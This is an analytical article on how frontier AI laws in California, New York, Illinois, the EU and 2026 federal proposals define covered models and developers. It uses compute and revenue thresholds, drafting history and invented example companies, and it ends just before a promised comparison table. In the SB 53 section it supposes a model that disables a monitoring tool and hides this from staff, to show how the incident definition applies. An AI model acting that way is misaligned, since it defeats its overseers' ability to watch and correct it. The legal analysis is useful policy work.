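# Coverage thresholds and definitions in frontier AI bills, and how much they matter

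## How a frontier AI law decides whom it binds

A frontier AI law places safety and transparency duties, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident to the authorities, on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules. Each law defines which models, developers and events it covers, and a developer outside those definitions has no duties under the law, however demanding those duties are.

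Legislators can change a law's scope by editing its definitions without changing its duties. Raising a revenue cutoff from $500 million to $5 billion, for example, could free some companies from a law's heaviest duties, even if the requirements for frameworks and incident reports stayed the same. Critics of narrow scope see such a change as another way to weaken the law, while defenders of narrow scope see it as sound targeting of the few companies that matter. The California legislature included something of both views in the opening findings of SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wants to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but concedes that models from such companies may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that more legislation may then be necessary.

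### Training compute and foundation models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform in order to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that can have a decimal point. (FLOPS, with a final capital S, usually means operations per second. That measures the speed of a chip, and the laws do not use it.)

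Engineers estimate the total training computation for a language model in advance by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). This rule of thumb applies to models that use all their parameters on every piece of text. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A chip that kept up 10^15 operations a second would take around 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

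The American state laws apply their compute threshold only to foundation models. SB 53 defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The general-purpose chatbots most people know meet all three conditions. A model that is trained only on weather records and only forecasts weather would presumably fail them, however much compute its training used.

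### Four tests

Between a developer and a duty stand up to four questions.

1. Is the model covered? In the state laws this turns on the foundation-model conditions and on training compute.
2. Is the developer covered, and in which size class? This turns on who did the training and on the company's revenue.
3. Is the activity covered? Some duties begin when training begins, some concern use inside the company, and some arise only on release. A law may also require a link to the state's territory.
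4. Does the risk or event meet the law's definition of harm?

Not every duty depends on all four tests. The basic transparency report in SB 53, for instance, has no harm test. But when a duty depends on several tests, all of them must be met, so changing any one can be enough to remove the duty.

### One developer under SB 53

Suppose a company called Tamarack plans to train the one-trillion-parameter model described above, using 9 × 10^25 operations in the main training run. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the main run alone would not bring Tamarack under the law.

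Tamarack then decides to add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. This uses another 2 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is now a frontier model. The law defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and it counts the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". If Tamarack planned the reinforcement learning from the start, it became a frontier developer on the first day of the original run.

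Another company might take a copy of Tamarack's finished model and adjust it with a tiny amount of extra compute. More than 10^26 operations went into the adjusted model, but the second company performed hardly any of them. SB 53 does not address this case directly, but the better reading of the same words seems to be that the second company is not a frontier developer.

The next test is the company's size. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are people or organizations that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Tamarack is independent and took in $320 million in 2025, so throughout 2026 it is a frontier developer but not a large one.

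In that class it owes a fairly short list of duties:

- Before or when it deploys the model, it must publish a transparency report with its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith.
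- It must report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.
- It must not gag or retaliate against employees responsible for handling such risks who report a serious danger or a violation, and it must tell them their rights.

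Which of these duties apply depends on what Tamarack does with the model. Under SB 53, a model is deployed once its developer lets outsiders use it, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. Giving an outside laboratory access mainly to evaluate the model does not count. If Tamarack keeps the model for its own engineers, it never has to publish a transparency report. The duty to report incidents applies whether or not the model is deployed, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved.

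Now suppose the model, while working inside the company, disables a monitoring tool and hides this from the staff. Whether Tamarack must report this depends on the definition of a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four branches require actual harm, meaning death, bodily injury, or a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation meant to elicit such behavior, and only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of a listed kind. Tamarack initially decides for itself whether the deception meets this test. If it concludes that the concealment was alarming but did not materially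 increase a risk of that size, it does not have to report.

Another weakness is that much of SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers without a fine for breaching them, because the section on civil penalties names only large frontier developers. If Tamarack recognizes a reportable incident in 2026 and does not report it, it breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek a penalty under that section. An employee whom Tamarack punished for speaking up could still sue under the whistleblower chapter.

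Tamarack's revenue rises to $600 million in 2026, so on 1 January 2027 it becomes a large frontier developer, although its model is the same as in December. It must now write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased model weights, uses outside assessors and handles incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarize its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule. It must give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. It faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework.

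### The thresholds now enacted

New York and Illinois copied most of this structure. The table compares their laws with California's and with the European rule, whose threshold is one-tenth as high.

| Law | Compute line for the model | Revenue line for the heaviest duties | Applies from | Who can change the compute line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | None | 2 August 2025 | European Commission, by delegated act |
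| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Legislature, after a yearly report |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Legislature, with recommendations possible in yearly reports from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Legislature, with recommendations possible in yearly reports from 2029 |

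California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the signing of Illinois's SB 315 to 6 July 2026. The Illinois House had passed the Senate's version 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments.

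Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider can contest this by arguing to the Commission that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper written soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, describes the EU's compute figure as sufficient but not necessary. In the three American states, by contrast, a foundation model must exceed 10^26 operations to be a frontier model, and no official can designate one below that threshold.

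The three state laws differ slightly in whom they cover. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits California's wording about the computing power a developer "intends to use", which makes it less clear whether a company partway through a training run already has duties there. California's SB 53 has no clause on location. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* nevertheless concludes that all three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever its offices are. New York's text supports that reading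 directly, but for California it has to rest on general principles about how far a state's law extends.

### Where 10^26 came from, and why drafters like bright lines

The 10^26 figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report to the federal government on what it called dual-use foundation models. *Legal Considerations* describes two definitions of these models in the order. The first was broad and covered models that showed, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The second was a temporary threshold that applied the reporting duty to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" until the Department of Commerce set technical conditions, which it was to update regularly.

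All three state laws repeat that phrase and that number. They omit the order's much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, and such a model might well fail their "broad data set" condition anyway. The order's number was a stopgap that a federal agency was supposed to replace. The order is no longer in force, and three states have fixed the number in statute without that agency to replace it.

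A compute threshold appeals to drafters because it gives them a bright line, a test with a plain yes or no answer. *Legal Considerations* gives several reasons why compute suits such a test. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute to train them. A developer can measure compute and can estimate it before training starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply and can plan for it. Capability tests generally have to wait until there is a model to test, and people may dispute the results. The revenue test in the definition of a large frontier developer is similarly convenient, since a company knows its revenue for last year.

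The same paper acknowledges that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so rules based on compute can drift away from their purpose. Better algorithms let developers get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed threshold may come to miss models as dangerous as those it once covered. A developer might also aim to finish just below the threshold, as Tamarack could have done by skipping some of its reinforcement learning.

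California's criteria also lean toward bright-line tests. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to favor tests that are simple, that a developer can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria and less well on the third. The transparency report that SB 53 requires does not include a model's training compute, so the public cannot use it to confirm that the model is above the threshold, and a developer that believes its model is below the threshold need not file anything. New York and Illinois will make coverage somewhat easier to check, because both require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and require the state to publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies consider themselves covered, but it will omit any company that wrongly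 considers itself exempt.

### Who may move the lines

The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind. It can amend the compute threshold, and add benchmarks and indicators, in response to developments such as algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. It does so through delegated acts, which the AI Act lets it adopt without a new law, although the European Parliament and the Council can object.

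No California agency can change the thresholds in SB 53 unless the legislature passes a new bill. The law requires the Department of Technology to assess recent developments every year and advise the legislature on any changes needed to three definitions: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and must align with a federal definition as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the law. A federal threshold could therefore influence California's recommendation even if Congress did not preempt state laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that amendments replaced this power with the annual report.

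Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as "designed to evolve", which seems generous given that the department can only advise. Orrick worries that cheaper computing will push more and more developers over the threshold. *Legal Considerations* raises the opposite concern, that capable models will fall below it. Both could happen, since the number of covered models could rise every year while their share of the total risk falls. A reviewer who looked only at the count would then think the law was expanding.

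New York's arrangement is looser still. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will report annually from 1 January 2028 and may include recommended updates to the act. The office can also make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, but the act does not expressly let it reset the thresholds. *Legal Considerations* explains that a regulation can clarify a statutory definition but usually cannot override it, so the office could probably say how developers should count their operations, but could not replace 10^26 with another figure. In Illinois, the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security must include any recommended updates in a report due by 1 January 2029 and yearly after that.

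There is a reasonable case for leaving these choices to legislatures, because a statute has greater democratic legitimacy than a regulation and courts have fewer grounds for striking it down. But legislation is slower. If California's legislature acts on the department's first report during 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028, more than four years after the executive order introduced 10^26 as a temporary figure.

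That first report is due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions through an online form, with a deadline of 1 June 2026 (*Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The state's tracker of agency reports showed no filing as of 7 August 2026 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

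## What the drafts of the California, New York and Illinois bills changed

The compute threshold stayed at 10^26 operations from the first drafts to the enacted laws, but legislators changed how much a developer must spend or earn to be covered, whether smaller models derived from a large one count, and who can revise the definitions. They often cut duties in the same round of amendments.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

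The California legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It had a separate test for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on duties for the result if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

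The cost test made the bill's scope depend on the price of computing, so a fall in that price would have exempted models near the line without any amendment. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, performing 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training run costs about $139 million and SB 1047 covers the model. At $1 an hour, the same run costs about $69 million and SB 1047 does not cover it.

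SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than those California later enacted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, summarizes the earlier bill's requirements. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the whole system down. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused serious harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offense. For a model that only just met the cost test, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

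Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting to regulating models by size. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill covered too much, because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. Together, these objections suggest a law that covers more models and considers how people use them.

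A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed and adds a revenue test for its heaviest duties. It does not address the smaller models he had worried about. The duties changed far more than the scope. Unlike the vetoed bill, SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Newsom may have found a narrow scope acceptable in a lighter law, or scope may never have been his main objection; his veto message is consistent with either explanation.

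### SB 53 in July 2025: a revenue test and more duties

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Amendments in July 2025 added the safety and transparency duties, at first with no financial threshold. As of 8 July, the bill applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. For a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to also require that the developer's revenue in the preceding year exceed $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier *SB 53* (2025), written for that hearing, notes that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for transparency rules.

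Committee staff said the revenue test would avoid undue burdens on smaller startups. They also presented it as a response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert group that Newsom had convened after his veto. The test suits the first purpose much better than the second. The working group had warned in June that compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to cover, and had suggested using it as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. But a developer must meet the revenue test as well as the compute threshold, so the test can only shorten the list of covered developers. It cannot add a small company whose dangerous model used 5 × 10^25 operations, which is the kind of gap Newsom had complained about. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build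 influential and risky models, and it gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

The same amendments deleted a legislative finding that the 10^26 threshold covered only well-funded developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. If that finding was accurate, the startup argument is weaker, because the revenue test could help only a company that spent that much on models while earning $100 million a year or less. Such a company would have rich investors and few customers, which is not what most people picture when they hear about protecting startups. There may still be a case for sparing it, but that case couldn't be based on a lack of money.

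The July amendments narrowed the bill's scope but added duties. Large developers would have to undergo yearly independent audits from 2030, disclose the capability levels at which they would take extra precautions, and alert the authorities within 24 hours to incidents that threatened imminent death or serious injury. The amendments also set the penalties, which the earlier text had left blank. The committee approved this version 10 to 0.

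### SB 53 in September 2025: changes to both at once

The next major amendments appeared on 5 September, near the end of the session. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final floor debate, lists thirteen changes. Six concern scope or the power to revise it, including changes to the definitions of harm and reportable incidents, four cut duties or penalties, and two do both. The last stops local governments from passing their own rules. The table compares the main changes to scope with the changes to audits and penalties.

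| | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | SB 53, 16 July 2025 | SB 53, 5 September 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute line | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Money test | Training cost over $100 million | None | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million, for the heaviest duties |
| Covered developer's smaller models | Only fine-tuned models above a separate line | Included unless the developer explains why not | Included unless the developer explains why not | Excluded |
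| Who may revise the scope | New state board, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after a yearly report |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | Yearly from 2030 | No |
| Highest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeat offenses | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |

The revenue figure rose fivefold, but the effect on developers was less uniform than that suggests. The July text gave duties only to developers that passed both tests. The September text created a lower tier, with a short list of duties for every developer above the compute line. Three developers that have each trained a model above 10^26 would have fared quite differently:

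- A developer with revenue of $50 million had no duties under the July text. Under the September text it must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and respect the whistleblower rules.
- Tamarack, the invented company from the previous section with revenue of $320 million, would have owed every duty in the July text. Under the September text it owes only the short list, and the Attorney General cannot fine it for a breach.
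- A developer with revenue of $800 million is in the top tier under both texts, although the September version asks less of it.

The September amendments extended the law to smaller developers, applied less of it to mid-sized ones and eased the requirements on the largest. They also counted the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Under the July wording, a laboratory with few sales of its own might have escaped even if it belonged to an enormous company. The drafts do not show how many developers fell into each group in 2025. Raising the threshold from $100 million to $500 million could have moved several companies out of the top tier or none, and finding out would require financial records.

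A less famous change may matter more. Under the July text, a large developer's duties covered its foundation models in general, including those far below 10^26 operations. It could leave a model out of its safety protocol, but it had to describe publicly how it decided that such models posed no material catastrophic risk. The September text limited the mandatory framework and transparency reports to models above the compute line. Suppose a large developer trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The July text would have required the developer to include the model in its protocol or justify leaving it out. The September text required neither, and only encouraged the developer to report serious incidents involving the model. A count of covered developers would not show this change, because the companies with the most advanced technology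 were still covered even though some of their models were now exempt from these requirements.

SB 53 also dropped SB 1047's separate test for fine-tuned models. If one company trains a model with 10^26 operations and another fine-tunes it with 4 × 10^25, the second company would have had duties under SB 1047, provided it spent more than $10 million. Under SB 53 it probably has none, because the computing it did itself is below the threshold.

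Successive drafts gave state agencies less power to change the definitions. SB 1047 would have let a state board revise its scope by regulation. SB 53's July text gave the Attorney General a narrower version of that power, and the September text replaced it with a requirement that the Department of Technology advise the legislature each year. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have lowered the compute threshold as training became more efficient, or switched to a test of capability, but only to cover well-resourced developers at the frontier. If smaller or less advanced developers seemed to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General would have had to report to the legislature with a proposal and wait for a new law. The September change therefore removed a way to keep the definitions current for leading companies, but it took away little power to cover small ones.

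Removing the audits weakened the bill, because nobody independent would have to check whether a company followed its own framework. According to the July analysis, developers should not assess their own compliance, and the audits were postponed to 2030 only so that enough qualified auditors could enter the market. The maximum penalty also fell, but not for every violation. The July text set a maximum of $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and $1 million for the first such violation. For an unknowing violation without such a risk, the maximum was $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix the problem before any fine. The September text set a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. This cut the maximum tenfold for the worst repeat offenders, left it unchanged for the worst first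 offenders, and raised it a hundredfold for minor violations. Business groups complained that a paperwork error might cost $1 million, and asked for a 60-day period to correct mistakes.

Some amendments fit neither category neatly. The July draft required developers to publish their assessments of the risks from internal use of their models. The September draft required only confidential summaries to the state, so officials would still get some of the information but the public would not. The September draft also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This is technically a scope change, because it narrows the definition of a covered employee, but that label is somewhat misleading because the change takes a protection away from outside testers and auditors, who may be the first to see a problem.

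### New York: two money tests removed and one added

The RAISE Act, which the New York legislature passed in June 2025, defined two kinds of frontier model. The first, much like in SB 1047, was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The second was a model made by knowledge distillation, or training on the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation can pass on much of the stronger model's ability for far less compute, so a compute threshold will usually miss the resulting model.

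The New York legislature narrowed the bill's distillation clause before passing it. As introduced, the clause covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version that passed covered a distilled model only if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computing. The New York State Senate has published both texts.

The clause also covered fewer companies than it first appears to. The act placed its duties on large developers, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that a large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A startup that spent $10 million distilling someone else's model would have owned a frontier model but had no duties, because it was not a large developer. The clause mainly brought in the small models that large developers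 distilled from their own big ones. Removing it in 2026 reduced the act's coverage of those models but did not free small distillers from any duties, since the act had not applied to them.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The March 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it, according to the text from the New York State Senate. The new article dropped the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's revenue test of $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says that this narrowed the group of developers with the fullest duties. That is true for developers with large computing budgets and modest revenue, but the new tests are wider for others, as these invented cases show.

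| Case | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company trains a model above 10^26 for $200 million and has revenue of $300 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Company trains a model above 10^26 for $80 million and has revenue of $900 million | No duties | Full duties |
| Company trains a model above 10^26 for $80 million and has revenue of $50 million | No duties | Basic duties |
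| Large developer with revenue of $2 billion distills its own frontier model into a small one for $10 million | Small model covered | Small model not covered |
| Startup distills another company's frontier model for $10 million and does no other training | No duties | No duties |

Cases like the second and third will become more common as computing gets cheaper, because more runs above 10^26 will cost less than $100 million. Dropping the cost test may therefore widen the law more over time than it did at first. The loss in the fourth case could also grow if developers rely more on small distilled models. The amended act counts the compute used in a model's original training run and in later modifications to it. A distilled model is usually a new, smaller model, so the compute used to train its teacher probably does not count.

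New York's duties also changed in both directions. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original act prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the amendment removed this prohibition. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The old maximums match what SB 1047's percentages would have set for a $100 million model. But the amendment added transparency reports, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and disclosure statements that identify a large developer's owners. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days. Removing the deployment ban was probably the most serious cut, since it was the only one of these provisions that could have kept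 a model off the market.

Cooley also lists yearly independent audits among the duties that the 2026 amendment removed. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says that an earlier amendment had already removed them. MultiState is more likely to be right. Cooley describes the distillation clause without its $5 million minimum, which matches the bill as introduced but not as passed, so it seems to have compared the 2026 amendment with an older version. Its statement that the amendment removed a section protecting whistleblowers may be wrong for the same reason. Duties that lawmakers had dropped before June 2025 do not belong in a count of what the governor's negotiations removed.

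### Illinois: the same scope with audits added

In 2026, Illinois's SB 315 adopted California's compute and revenue thresholds but required large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 1 January 2028. California's July 2025 draft would have started audits two years later. The House passed the Senate's version of SB 315 without amendment, so the bill's scope and duties did not change at the final stage.

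Illinois's law imposes more duties than California's but has the same scope, except that it omits the words "intends to use". The audits strengthen the law for every large developer it covers. They do not address a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, a small model distilled from a large one, or a company with $400 million in revenue. Whether Illinois has the stronger law overall depends on how much of the risk comes from those models and companies.

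### Reasons on the record

California's committee staff wrote that legislators had narrowed SB 53 in September "to address opposition concerns". That explanation fits the removal of the Attorney General's power to decide who was subject to the law, which the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations had strongly opposed in July. It fits the increase in the revenue figure to $500 million less well. The same groups had argued that the law should focus on the risk of each model rather than the developer's size, and they too cited DeepSeek. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded them making the same objection again after the increase. In the letters reproduced in the analyses, no opponent asks for a $500 million test.

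The associations' argument is worth considering even if it served the interests of some of those making it. Large companies would be covered in any case, and a test based on risk could put their smaller competitors under the same rules. Anthropic took the other side in its letter supporting SB 53, writing that the exemptions spared smaller companies that were less likely to develop powerful models. Both positions depend on claims about how capable small developers' models are, and neither letter includes measurements to support them.

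Letters of this kind also don't always reflect the current text of a bill. In July the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, attacked SB 53's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", though the bill had no such threshold. SB 1047 did, and the group may have carried its argument over from the year before. In September the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the new amendments had been printed only late the previous week.

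The sources give two reasons for the changes to New York's bill. The first is that a developer can comply more easily with two similar laws than with two different ones, and both Cooley and Morrison Foerster expect the amendment to help. The second is that the bill needed the governor's signature. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that New York lawmakers traditionally do not send a bill to the governor until she asks for it, and that for a controversial bill she can wait until the end of the year. In the meantime she can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to make to a bill it has already passed. A veto was a real possibility, since Hochul had vetoed a ban on non-compete agreements in December 2023 after lawmakers passed it that June. Caitlin Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that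 pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, and that the resulting text was closer to California's.

We can therefore be fairly confident that Hochul wanted changes before she would sign, but much less confident that she needed all of them, because negotiators do not usually disclose the least they would accept. She might have accepted the $500 million test and left the distillation clause alone, or accepted lower penalties and kept the ban on dangerous deployment.

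California's votes also don't show whether the July text would have passed a floor vote in the Assembly or whether the governor would have signed it. The committee's 10 to 0 vote in July suggests that audits and a $100 million revenue test were no obstacle at that stage. The state Senate's 37 to 0 vote is weaker evidence because it came before the July amendments added the safety and transparency duties.

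Illinois enacted an audit requirement nine months after California enacted a law without one. This weakens the argument that no state could have enacted such a requirement, although Illinois acted later and had no earlier veto like Newsom's. There is less evidence about the dropped scope provisions. New York enacted a distillation clause in December 2025, but Hochul signed it expecting lawmakers to amend the act, and they repealed the clause three months later. Her signature is therefore poor evidence that she would have accepted the clause permanently. None of the three states has enacted a revenue test as low as $100 million.

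## Where the federal proposals of 2026 draw their lines

California, New York and Illinois cover nearly the same companies. The federal proposals of 2026 define coverage quite differently, and they would stop states from enforcing many of their own rules. A company outside the federal definitions might therefore have no federal duties and lose its state duties too.

### The June draft: a floor under the whole law

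On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft, a text legislators publish for comment before introducing a bill. It kept the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations and their $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a company also needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer. The state laws set no minimum revenue for that broader category.

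Under California's SB 53, a company with revenue of $30 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must report critical safety incidents, and must publish a basic transparency report if it deploys the model. The June draft would have required neither. Such companies are probably rare. At $2 per chip-hour, and on the assumptions used for SB 1047, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million, so the draft's revenue floor could exempt only a company that spent nearly three times its yearly revenue on one model.

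The heaviest duty in the draft fell on developers with revenue above $500 million. They would have had to hire an independent verification organization, a federally licensed outside body, within a year of enactment and every six months after that. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies above that threshold.

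### The FRONTIER Act: three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan then put the safety provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms that only "very large" developers would need a licensed verifier. The bill has three tiers, each adding to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the tier adds |
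| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

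All of the financial figures are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. Revenue of $5 billion over three years averages about $1.67 billion a year, so the revenue needed to trigger the licensed verifier rose a little more than threefold from the June draft, not tenfold. The $50 million figure for the middle tier averages less than $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million. The spending tests average about $333 million and $3.3 billion a year.

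The bill therefore widened coverage in some places and narrowed it in others. It dropped the June draft's revenue floor, so every developer above the compute line has at least the basic duties. Breaching those duties carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. SB 53 has no such fines for smaller frontier developers.

The bill's strongest power has no financial test either. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier developer's work on a model, including internal use, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. This is the only part of the bill that expressly addresses distillation. However, an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone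 who knowingly acts with them, so it would probably not stop an unrelated party who distilled the model independently.

### What moved up a tier

In the June draft, a licensed verifier would have checked whether a large developer complied with the law and its own framework, and whether the framework was good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers get a yearly audit of compliance, but only very large developers get an assessment of whether their framework is good enough.

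Suppose a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons, but the tests it describes are too easy. A compliance auditor could report substantial compliance if the company ran those tests. A licensed verifier would have to judge whether the tests and safeguards reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it, and recommend corrections if they did not. The verifier would report at least every six months, issue a further report within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer held, and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

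The middle tier has some protection against weak frameworks, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for all frameworks, including those of large developers. But these requirements would be general and set in advance, so they could miss failures in a particular company's safeguards that a verifier could find by examining its models.

A practical argument for reserving verifiers for the top tier is that they may be scarce. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether licensed verifiers can meet demand. It also delays the duty to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier that can take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027 and the first such verifier were licensed in March 2028, very large developers would have until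 March 2029 to hire one. Large developers would need their frameworks and first auditors by July 2028.

### Who ends up where

The table applies the financial tests to five invented companies. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and neither its annual revenue nor its annual AI development spending has changed for three years.

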